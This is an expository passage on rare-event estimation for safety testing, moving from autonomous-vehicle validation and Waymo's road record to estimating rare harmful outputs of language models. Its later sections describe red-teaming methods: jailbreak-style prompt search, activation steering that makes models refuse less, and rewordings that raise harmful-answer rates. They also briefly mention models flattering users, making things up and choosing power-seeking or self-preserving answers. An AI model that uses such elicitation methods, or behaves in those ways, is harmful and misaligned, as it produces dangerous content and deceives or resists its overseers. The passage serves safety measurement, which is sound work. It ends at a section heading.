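Even with a perfect base distribution, the estimated crash rate will be wrong if the scenarios that end in a crash in the simulator differ from those that do on the road. This error is in the failure indicator $I(x)$, and running more simulations doesn't reduce it.

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues propose a test for it. The tester estimates the failure probability once from road data, $\hat\theta^r$, and once from simulation, $\hat\theta^s$, and accepts the simulator if

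$$\Pr\big(|\hat\theta^s-\hat\theta^r|<\varepsilon\big) > 1-\alpha.$$

In one worked example, 500 road scenarios contain 17 near misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones contain 45 (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but the calculation gives only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91%. The simulator passes only after its makers improve it, when it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%).

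The test works for near misses because they are common. If the probability of a crash is one in a million, 500 road scenarios would almost certainly contain no crash, and a simulator in which cars can never crash would match them perfectly. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that small road samples will usually contain no failures when failures are this rare, so they also want evidence about the simulator's physics and development. The simulator and road estimates can also agree when the simulated failures are quite different from the real ones.

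These errors can also make a car look more dangerous than it is. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests built around critical situations ignore what the car can physically do and include situations that no driver could survive. Such a situation has little effect on an importance-sampling estimate if the fitted distribution correctly gives it a probability close to zero, but if the distribution makes it too likely, the estimated crash rate will be too high.

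### Updating the profile from fleet data

A company with cars on the road can keep correcting its operational profile, and importance sampling lets it reuse the same simulated runs each time. The runs don't depend on $\hat f$, so the tester replaces only the numerator of each weight. In the toy example, the 770 runs made under the wrong mean are enough to estimate the failure probability under the right mean of 1.2, which requires only about 640. This works as long as the old proposal covers the failures that matter under the new profile. Reweighting can't add road users or objects that the simulator lacks.

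The profile also keeps changing. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues give new roads and roadworks as examples, and describe keeping up with such changes as an open problem.

Fleet data can also reveal surprises before they cause harm. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe a safety argument in which the operator monitors unusual events and near misses and responds before a similar event causes a loss. They warn that the argument must account for surprises that affect many cars at once. For instance, a power cut may disrupt a whole fleet within minutes, long before anyone can repair the software. Such events also violate the assumption of independent trials that the usual confidence intervals rely on.

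In Koopman's harder case, this monitoring would reveal only 1% of the surprises after a billion miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about a quarter of that distance.

### Worst-case bounds over nearby distributions

A tester who doesn't trust $\hat f$ can compute the highest failure probability among distributions close to it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) shows how to do this efficiently. A distribution counts as close if its *Wasserstein distance* from $\hat f$ is at most $\delta$, which the tester chooses. This distance is roughly how far scenarios have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

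Finding the worst distribution sounds hard, since there are infinitely many candidates, but a theorem by Blanchet and Murthy gives a simple answer. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from scenario $x$ to the nearest failure. The worst case is

$$p_* = \Pr\nolimits_{\hat f}\big(d(x)\le u\big), \qquad\text{with } u \text{ chosen so that}\quad E_{\hat f}\big[d(x)^2;\ d(x)\le u\big]=\delta^2,$$

where the expectation counts only scenarios within distance $u$ of a failure. One can picture a pessimist with a limited budget for moving scenarios, who spends it on the safe scenarios closest to failure and pushes each one just over the edge. The bound is the probability, under the original distribution, of a failure region enlarged by $u$ on every side.

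The formula gives a conservative bound in the toy example. For the set of candidate distributions to include the true one, which has a mean of 1.2, $\delta$ must be at least 0.28. The enlarged region then includes every hazard above about 6.3 instead of 14, and the bound is $1.8\times10^{-3}$, which is valid but about 200 times the true failure probability and 2,000 times the original estimate. Even a $\delta$ just large enough to allow a 1% error in the mean gives a bound 33 times the estimate, although such an error changes the actual failure probability by only about 15%. The bound is so much larger because the set also includes distributions in which almost all the change happens right at the edge of failure.

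The gap between the ordinary estimate and the worst case grows as failures become rarer. For normally distributed scenarios whose nearest failure is $r$ standard deviations from the average, the ordinary estimate shrinks roughly like $e^{-r^2/2}$. Ahn and colleagues prove that the worst case eventually shrinks no faster than $\delta^2/r^2$. Such a bound can therefore confirm a very low crash rate only if $\delta$ is tiny, and the tester would need good data about the tail to justify a tiny $\delta$. Their efficient algorithm assumes normally distributed inputs and a convex failure region, meaning that every mixture of two failing scenarios also fails. A car with two unrelated faults would usually violate the convexity condition.

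A more useful check is often to recompute the estimate under a few plausible alternatives, such as a heavier tail or more frequent cut-ins. This doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right, but it shows which assumption affects it most.

### Restricting the design domain

An operator can keep the car out of a poorly understood situation instead of estimating the risk there. This rule sets the situation's share of real driving to zero.

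On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the freeway service an imminent hazard. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three Waymo cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were blocking Interstate 280. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones, and the Burlingame incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. The company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

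A freeway ban is easy to enforce because freeways are on the map. Construction zones are harder to exclude because they appear and move, and surface streets have them too. A car has to recognise a construction zone to stay out of it, and recognising them was part of the original problem.

Robotaxi companies also rely on remote assistants, who help when a car is unsure what to do. Koopman considers them essential for safety in unfamiliar situations, but points out that the car has to know when to ask for help. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in those situations. The assistant also needs enough time to understand the scene, possibly tens of seconds.

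### Waymo's road record

By mid-2026 Waymo had driven far enough for a direct comparison with human drivers. Over its 271.3 million driverless miles it had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. It had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

The total of about 182 injury crashes is enough to measure the injury-crash rate to within about 15%. This is a crude Monte Carlo estimate whose base distribution is real driving, so rare surprises occur in their true proportions and other drivers react to the actual car. By RAND's figures, measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 32 times the distance if that rate is close to the human one.

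The comparison still requires a distribution for human driving. Crash rates differ between parts of a city, so Waymo weights the human rate in each area by the share of its own miles driven there. It can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes police never record.

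An independent study of about 50 million driverless miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). However, Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had the higher rate in Austin, one of the four cities studied between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different period and a narrower class of crashes.

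Good results on city streets don't necessarily transfer to freeways, which Waymo's human benchmark excludes. The regulator acted on freeway incidents that Waymo says caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in a crash count or changed Waymo's injury figures even if the benchmark had included freeways.

None of the accelerated estimates described so far comes with a later check against the same vehicle's crash rate on public roads. Research vehicles seldom drive enough miles for such a check. Waymo's vehicles do, but Waymo compares their crash record with that of human drivers, not with a rate predicted before deployment. Waymo has had enough injury crashes that a prediction ten times too low would be obvious. Kodiak, a driverless-truck company, describes a risk assessment that estimates its expected collision rate, which road data could test.

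### What regulators accept as evidence

To resume freeway service in California, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. As ABC News describes it, this requirement sets no target crash rate. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 also allow scenario tests without making a crash rate estimated by accelerated testing the sole basis for approval.

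This approach suits known hazards better than unknown ones. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise industry safety standards for concentrating on specifically identified hazards. They argue that without a human driver to deal with everything else, the car's designers become responsible for a much wider range of situations.

Scenario tests also rely on the assumption that a car that passes a hard case will pass easier ones. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that this assumption was false for most of them. Such a car's success in a difficult construction zone would be weak evidence that it can handle a simple one.

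## From vehicles to neural networks and language-model inputs, 2018–2026

Vehicle researchers fitted their base distributions to recordings of real traffic. From 2018, others applied rare-event estimation to neural networks more widely. They seldom had such recordings, so they made up a distribution of inputs, such as randomly generated race tracks, images with random noise or random strings of words. The tester draws an input from this distribution and asks how often the system fails. (Methods that fix the prompt and sample a language model's outputs came later.)

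### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested agents that had learned two simulated tasks by trial and error. One agent drove a car round a track and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if it fell. The tester could choose only the starting condition $x$ (the shape of the track or the body's initial pose). A typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, and its training had taken only 300,000 runs. Each run was scored only as a failure or not, so a cross-entropy search would have had no graded score to guide it.

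Uesato and colleagues solved this by using data from the agent's own training. An agent fails often early in training, and the training process can record every failure along with its starting condition. The researchers trained a network on these records to predict $h(x)$, the probability of failure from starting condition $x$. The network also took the stage of training as an input, so it could use data from weak early agents to predict the final agent's failures.

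The best proposal differs slightly from the one for cut-ins, because the same start can end in failure on one run and success on the next. The term that determines the sample size becomes $\int h(x)\,f(x)^2/q(x)\,dx$, and the proposal that minimises it is

$$q(x) \propto f(x)\sqrt{h(x)}.$$

If $h$ is always 0 or 1, this proposal reduces to the ideal $q^*$. Otherwise the square root gives extra runs to mildly dangerous starts. A start with a 1% chance of failure gets a tenth of the boost given to one that always fails, instead of the hundredth it would get without the square root.

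To sample from this proposal, the tester draws a start from the base distribution and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{h(x)}$. Rejected starts take almost no compute because they are never simulated. Multiplying every prediction by the same constant leaves the proposal unchanged, so the network needs to learn only the relative danger of different starts, which it can learn from data on weaker agents.

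| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure: ordinary sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find one failure: with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Acceleration factor in runs | 198 | 3,100 |
| Runs to estimate the failure probability: ordinary sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure probability: with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Acceleration factor in runs | 14 | 34 |

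The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the truth, with 95% confidence. Estimation gains much less than finding a failure does, because an estimate has to cover all the dangerous starts.

Uesato and colleagues compared their estimates with very long ordinary tests, of 5 million runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. This comparison is better evidence of good coverage than the small number of runs. They argue that the small number proves good coverage because a badly undersampled failure would have made the variance very large, but as the unrecognised trailer showed, that happens only if the test draws such a failure. Even with the comparison, an estimate within a factor of three of the truth can miss up to two-thirds of the failure probability.

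The method assumes that the final agent fails in much the same situations as its predecessors. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it won't work if the failures look nothing alike. In a comparison that hints at how this could happen, they reran every start that had caused a failure in training. This usually exposed a humanoid failure sooner than random testing did, but it exposed none for one agent that still fell from other starts. Training had fixed the recorded failures and left others in place, as in Koopman's example of 100,000 kinds of surprise.

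### Random noise on images

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied multilevel splitting to image classifiers in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They avoided importance sampling because it works poorly with many variables, and an image has at least one per pixel. An image classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the label with the highest score. Their danger score was the highest score among the wrong labels minus the right label's score, so a value above zero meant a misclassification.

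They also tested a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. For each of 500 safety properties, other software had already proved whether any input could violate it. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that had one, typically in about three seconds each. Drawing ten billion ordinary samples took about three minutes per property and missed the violations for eight of the 172.

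The base distribution made every input within a fixed distance of the original equally likely. This is convenient, but fog or dirt on a lens doesn't change pixels that way. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues estimated a probability of misclassification as low as $e^{-250}$, or about one in $10^{109}$. Such estimates can show that one network is more robust than another, but no camera will take enough pictures for an error that rare to be likely. Webb and colleagues add that if someone is deliberately trying to fool the network, the distance to the nearest misclassified image may matter more than how common such images are.

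### Random prompts and one target token

A language model reads text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) always took the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt always produced the same output and only the prompt was random. A "failure" occurred when the model output a chosen target token.

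They defined eight base distributions. One strung together English words, each drawn according to its frequency in English text. Others used Spanish tokens, hexadecimal characters, or Python code that always ended in a colon. One began with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continued in random capitals and punctuation. Apart from such fixed parts, every token was independent of the rest, so the probability of a prompt was simply a product:

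$$p(x) = p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2)\cdots p_k(x_k).$$

(Language-model researchers write the base distribution as $p(x)$. The probability of failure is $P$ from here on.)

The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could run 4.3 billion random prompts through each and count the outputs. They chose target outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to roughly 65,000 prompts, usually too few for ordinary sampling to produce the target even once.

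Two of the methods were importance samplers. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) skews each position in the prompt separately:

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T},$$

where $s_i(x_i)$ estimates how much the token $x_i$ raises the target's logit and $T$ controls the strength of the skew. The method updates these estimates after every batch. It can't represent combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens of the prompt match.

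*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) can, because it skews whole prompts according to the target's logit, $M_t(x)$:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the program takes a random walk, replacing one token at a time and accepting or rejecting each change. Wu and Hilton adapted the rule for proposing changes from an algorithm that searches for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's safety training. Both samplers use the logit as the surrogate.

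The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*, which estimates the tail from the model's internal numbers, or activations, on ordinary prompts, without searching for a prompt that produces the target. The simpler version, *Gaussian Logit Difference*, fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) splits the final activations into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target and one containing everything else. It then combines the first part from each prompt with the second part from every other prompt. With 65,000 prompts, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial cases, which are representative only if the two parts are independent.

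The table converts Wu and Hilton's squared errors in the logarithm of the probability into typical error factors. An entry of 5 means estimates were typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
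| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling performed best. ITGIS was the better method on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But the estimates were typically off by a factor of five, which is large given that a single well-chosen guess for all targets is off by only a factor of 14.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find failures before it can weight them. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work back from an output to an input. No search would find a prompt that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

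### The 2026 re-evaluation

The importance samplers often returned an estimate of exactly zero because they found no prompt that produced the target. Wu and Hilton's main scoring rule is infinite for such an estimate, so they adjusted each method's raw estimates $\hat P$ with the formula $a\hat P^{\,c}+b$. The constant $b$ turned every zero into a small positive number. They chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ using the true probabilities of other targets, which a tester facing a real rare failure doesn't have.

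In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a rule that can score a zero as it stands. For a true probability $P$, it is

$$L = P^{\alpha-2}\int_{P}^{\hat P} (t-P)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite, and $\alpha$ controls how heavily the rule penalizes overestimates relative to underestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low both lose about 3 points. At $\alpha = 2$, which is Wu and Hilton's rule apart from $\varepsilon$, the high estimate loses 1.4 points and the low one loses 6.7. The rule is *proper*, meaning that an estimator can't improve its expected score by reporting something other than its actual estimate.

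Parulekar and Liu also brought splitting to language models. Changing text in small steps is awkward because tokens are discrete, so their method, GA-AMLS, moves through activations instead. Its danger score is the target's logit minus the best rival's, and the target wins when this reaches zero. They ran it on the same models and types of prompt. The four-layer results, without any adjustment, were as follows (lower is better):

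| Method | Loss with even penalties ($\alpha=1.5$) | Loss with harsher penalties for underestimates ($\alpha=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 707 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 380 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS (splitting) | 28 | 4,550 |

The importance samplers fell from first place to last, mostly because they often gave estimates of zero. When the true probability is one in ten million, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 330 points at $\alpha = 1.5$, over a hundred times the penalty for a tenfold error. The size of this gap depends partly on the choice of $\varepsilon$, but a safety tester would want to know that a method often estimates zero risk where some exists.

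When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, GA-AMLS also performed best on the one-layer model and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, QLD performed best on all three models because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. That bias is useful in a cautious audit, but it would also produce many false alarms.

The ranking is less certain for the rarest targets because their "true" probabilities are estimates. A one-in-a-billion output appears about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its estimated probability has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD under equal penalties. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

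GA-AMLS samples activations from a curve fitted to those of ordinary prompts, so it estimates the failure probability under that curve. Vehicle researchers met the same weakness when they used fitted tails. In a check on 12 targets with hexadecimal prompts, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a normal distribution, compared with 8% with the heavier-tailed curve that Parulekar and Liu usually use. Some of the sampled activations may not correspond to any possible prompt. It is unknown whether the results hold for models much larger than four layers.

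### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with commercial models and asked how bad the worst of 100,000 queries would be if a developer had tested 1,000. Their method extrapolates from an ordinary sample, without oversampling dangerous queries or using importance weights.

The method needs a graded measure of risk, so Jones and colleagues estimated each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in a single trial, but its elicitation probability is 0.01%. The forecast can use this probability even for queries that have not produced a harmful answer.

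*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of only three families of distributions, whatever the original distribution looked like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel family, for a transformed version of the elicitation probability. If $e_n$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, the assumption implies that for large $n$

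$$-\ln e_n = C\,n^{-k}.$$

They estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest values in the test and use the formula to extrapolate.

As an invented example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then $-\ln e_n$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2 as $n$ rises from 100 to 1,000, so each tenfold increase in $n$ divides it by 1.5. By the formula, one query in 10,000 should exceed 0.2%, one in 100,000 should exceed 1.7%, and one in a million should exceed 6.5%. A developer who had seen only harmless answers could therefore expect some users to find a query that elicits a harmful answer about once in 15 tries.

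Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another language model, without the usual safety training, wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. In most tests, the researchers forecast whether the model would produce one specific sentence, because they could calculate that probability directly. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast behaviour across 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

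Across these settings, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual highest elicitation probability, as did 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% that fell outside the factor of ten must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of these misses involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst.

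In a smaller test closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often different developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

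The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even if they do, the ten worst test queries may give no information about a rarer kind. If one query in 50,000 uses a trick unlike all the others, a test of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including it. The fitted curve can't be used to predict such a query, just as the curve for ordinary drivers couldn't be used to predict the drunk one.

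### Where the base distributions came from

| Work | Base distribution | Who or what set it | Does it describe real use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2016 lane-change study | Curves fitted to recorded cut-ins | Drivers around Ann Arbor | Yes, except in the extrapolated tail |
| Uesato and colleagues | Random tracks and poses | The designers of the simulated tasks | No |
| Webb and colleagues | Uniform noise around an input | The researchers | No |
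| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Independent random tokens | The researchers, mostly using token frequencies from real text and code | The frequencies mostly do, the prompts don't |
| Jones and colleagues | Queries imitating an attacker | A language model following the researchers' instructions | Possibly, but they did not compare it with real queries |

An advantage of an invented distribution is that the numerator of every importance weight is exact, whereas the vehicle researchers had to estimate it. Random tokens are therefore good for comparing methods, but the resulting probabilities don't measure how often users will see a failure.

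AI companies have an equivalent of recorded driving in the prompts that users send them. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or from a small trial release. Their method could use these queries directly because it needs only a sample. Importance sampling also needs the probability of each prompt, which a log of past prompts doesn't provide. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the inputs with a second language model, which would assign a probability to every prompt it could write. But the estimate would then apply to that model's prompts, much as O'Kelly and colleagues' estimates applied to simulated drivers who imitated real ones.

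Wu and Hilton also see a use for a deliberately unrealistic input distribution, wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might meet. A tester could use it to estimate whether a catastrophic output is possible. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that random inputs couldn't trigger one by accident. The tester could treat a positive estimate as a warning, but not as the rate of harm in actual use.

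Even a perfect record of past prompts goes out of date because, as Jones and colleagues point out, attackers adapt their queries to the model and users find new applications as models improve. Drivers who react to an automated car also change the base distribution, but they do so by accident, whereas attackers look for prompts on which the model fails.

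## Rare outputs of language models, 2026

Vehicle researchers have to estimate their base distribution from recordings of real driving. A tester who fixes one prompt and asks how often a language model answers it harmfully already has the base distribution, because it is the model itself. The model writes an answer $y$ token by token. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one at random, so the probability of a whole answer to the prompt $x$ is

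$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before step $t$. Anyone who has the model's parameters can compute every factor.

Suppose a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 under the tested model, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 under an altered model that serves as the proposal. The products are 0.01 and 0.1, so the importance weight is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, calculated without curve fitting or tail extrapolation. However, the weight is exact only for one prompt and one set of sampling settings. For example, a service that never draws very improbable tokens has a different base distribution from one that can draw any token.

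In Wu and Hilton's tests, only the prompt was random. Four papers from 2026 hold the prompt fixed and study the randomness in the output.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Many safety tests take a single answer to each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this misses. The researchers gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreak. For each request, they compared the model's *greedy* answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

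| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one greedy answer and are ten percentage points apart after 10,000.

The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show a "harmful" answer even for a model that never gave one. If the judge's mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, Olmo's result implies that it wrongly flagged at most about two in 100,000 of Olmo's harmless answers. If it was as accurate on Llama's answers, most of Llama's 74% is real.

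### Steering a model towards failure

Angell and colleagues built a proposal model to estimate the probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples. They used *activation steering*, which shifts a model's internal activations as it generates text, to make each model refuse less often. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the text further from what the original model would write, so the importance weights vary more.

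Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the original. The first blends the two models' probabilities at every token. If the original supplies a tenth of the blend, no token's ratio can exceed 10. This is a much weaker safeguard than mixing in whole runs from the base distribution, because the ratios for 20 tokens could still multiply to $10^{20}$. The second adjustment lets the steered model write only the opening of the answer. The original then takes over, so every later ratio is 1. Feng and colleagues left most of the traffic unaltered for the same reason. A version of the cross-entropy method uses a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the blend and the handover point, and the same proposal is then used for all 313 requests.

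With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with crude Monte Carlo estimates from 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, for example 500 answers to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

At a rate of one in 10,000, though, a sample of 10,000 ordinary answers provides only a rough check. It contains one harmful answer on average, and if it contains exactly one, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about three in a million to six in 10,000. The comparison also left out every request for which crude Monte Carlo found no harmful answers, and those are the rarest cases. The evidence therefore supports the method only down to rates of about one in 10,000. The method also produced estimates as low as $5\times10^{-12}$, but nobody has checked them, and under-coverage would tend to make such estimates too low.

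Angell and colleagues also used the method to estimate how often two models flattered the user or made things up in response to innocent but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. With 20 questions for each trait, importance sampling was at least as accurate as crude Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer trait.

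### Rewording the request

The exact base distribution for one prompt is little help in predicting a model's outputs for another, even when the two prompts mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without telling it to make them more persuasive. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. Phi-4, for example, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread".

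Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, so the researchers checked it by ordinary sampling. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original to 61% with the rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

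The problem of the base distribution also applies to wordings. If users asked Phi-4 the xenophobia question in each of the 26 wordings equally often, the average chance of a harmful answer would be at least 0.7%, with nearly all of it coming from the riskiest wordings. The estimate for the original wording would be lower than this average by a factor of several thousand, even though its importance weights were exact.

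With estimates for many wordings, a tester can predict the worst case among new ones. If $Q$ is the probability of a harmful answer to a randomly chosen query, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent queries exceeds a threshold $\tau$ is

$$1-\Pr(Q\le\tau)^n.$$

Angell and colleagues estimated $\Pr(Q\le\tau)$ from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70%. This was an easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. Their estimates could still improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who mostly had to use the probability of one specific sentence.

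### Failures too rare to supply examples

Steering requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, and tuning the proposal requires some failures in the samples. A tester may have neither if the model fails only once in a billion times. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a proposal without any examples. The proposal is a copy of the tested model, and training changes its parameters slightly until the copy fails often.

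They start by splitting the variance in two. Let $r$ be the share of the proposal's outputs that are failures, $q^*$ the base distribution restricted to failures (the ideal proposal), and $q_F$ the actual proposal restricted to failures. The sample-size formula from the lane-change study then becomes

$$n \ge \frac{z^2}{\beta^2}\left[\underbrace{\frac{1-r}{r}}_{\text{event scarcity}}+\underbrace{\frac{D}{r}}_{\text{weight dispersion}}\right],\qquad D=E_{q_F}\!\left[\left(\frac{q^*(y)}{q_F(y)}-1\right)^{2}\right].$$

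*Event scarcity* is large when the proposal seldom fails. *Weight dispersion* is large when the proposal fails in different proportions from the original model.

Suppose that half of a proposal's outputs are failures. If the different kinds of failure appear in the right proportions, the bracket equals 1 and the tester needs 96 outputs for a 20% margin at 95% confidence. Now suppose the model has two equally common kinds of failure, but the proposal produces one 99 times as often as the other. Then $D$ is about 24 and the tester needs about 4,750 outputs, even though half of the proposal's outputs are still failures.

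Each half of the variance gets its own term in training. A surrogate $S(y)$ rewards progress towards failure, and a regulariser $R(y)$ penalises departures from the original model. Training maximises the average of

$$S(y)-\lambda R(y)$$

over outputs drawn from the current proposal.

If the "failure" is that a certain token $v$ appears in a text of $L$ tokens, Yang and colleagues use as the surrogate the average log-probability of that token over all positions:

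$$S(y)=\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log q(v\mid y_{<t}).$$

Even a token that never appears has some probability at every position, and training can raise it. The surrogate may also reward harmless outputs, since the failure indicator later scores them zero and they only waste samples. Leaving out some kinds of failure is more serious because it leads to under-coverage. In a small check, the researchers tested a proposal trained for the single word "connect" on events that also required other tokens or allowed other tokens instead, and the error grew with the mismatch.

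A natural regulariser would be $D$ itself, but $D$ depends most heavily on failures that the proposal rarely draws, and a batch of outputs usually contains none of those. Yang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, added up along the text:

$$R(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{u}q(u\mid y_{<t})\log\frac{q(u\mid y_{<t})}{p(u\mid y_{<t})}.$$

The inner sum covers the whole vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, so each position gives information about both the token the proposal drew and the tokens it did not.

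The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, also has to change during training. If $\lambda$ is too low, the proposal settles on a few easy ways to fail and the estimate is too low. If $\lambda$ is too high, failures stay rare. An automatic control computes the effective sample size of each batch and raises $\lambda$ when that size falls below a target. It uses the weights of all outputs until a tenth of the batch are failures, then only the weights of the failures. Yang and colleagues caution that a proposal can have a good effective sample size and still miss some ways to fail.

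### Results on 319 events

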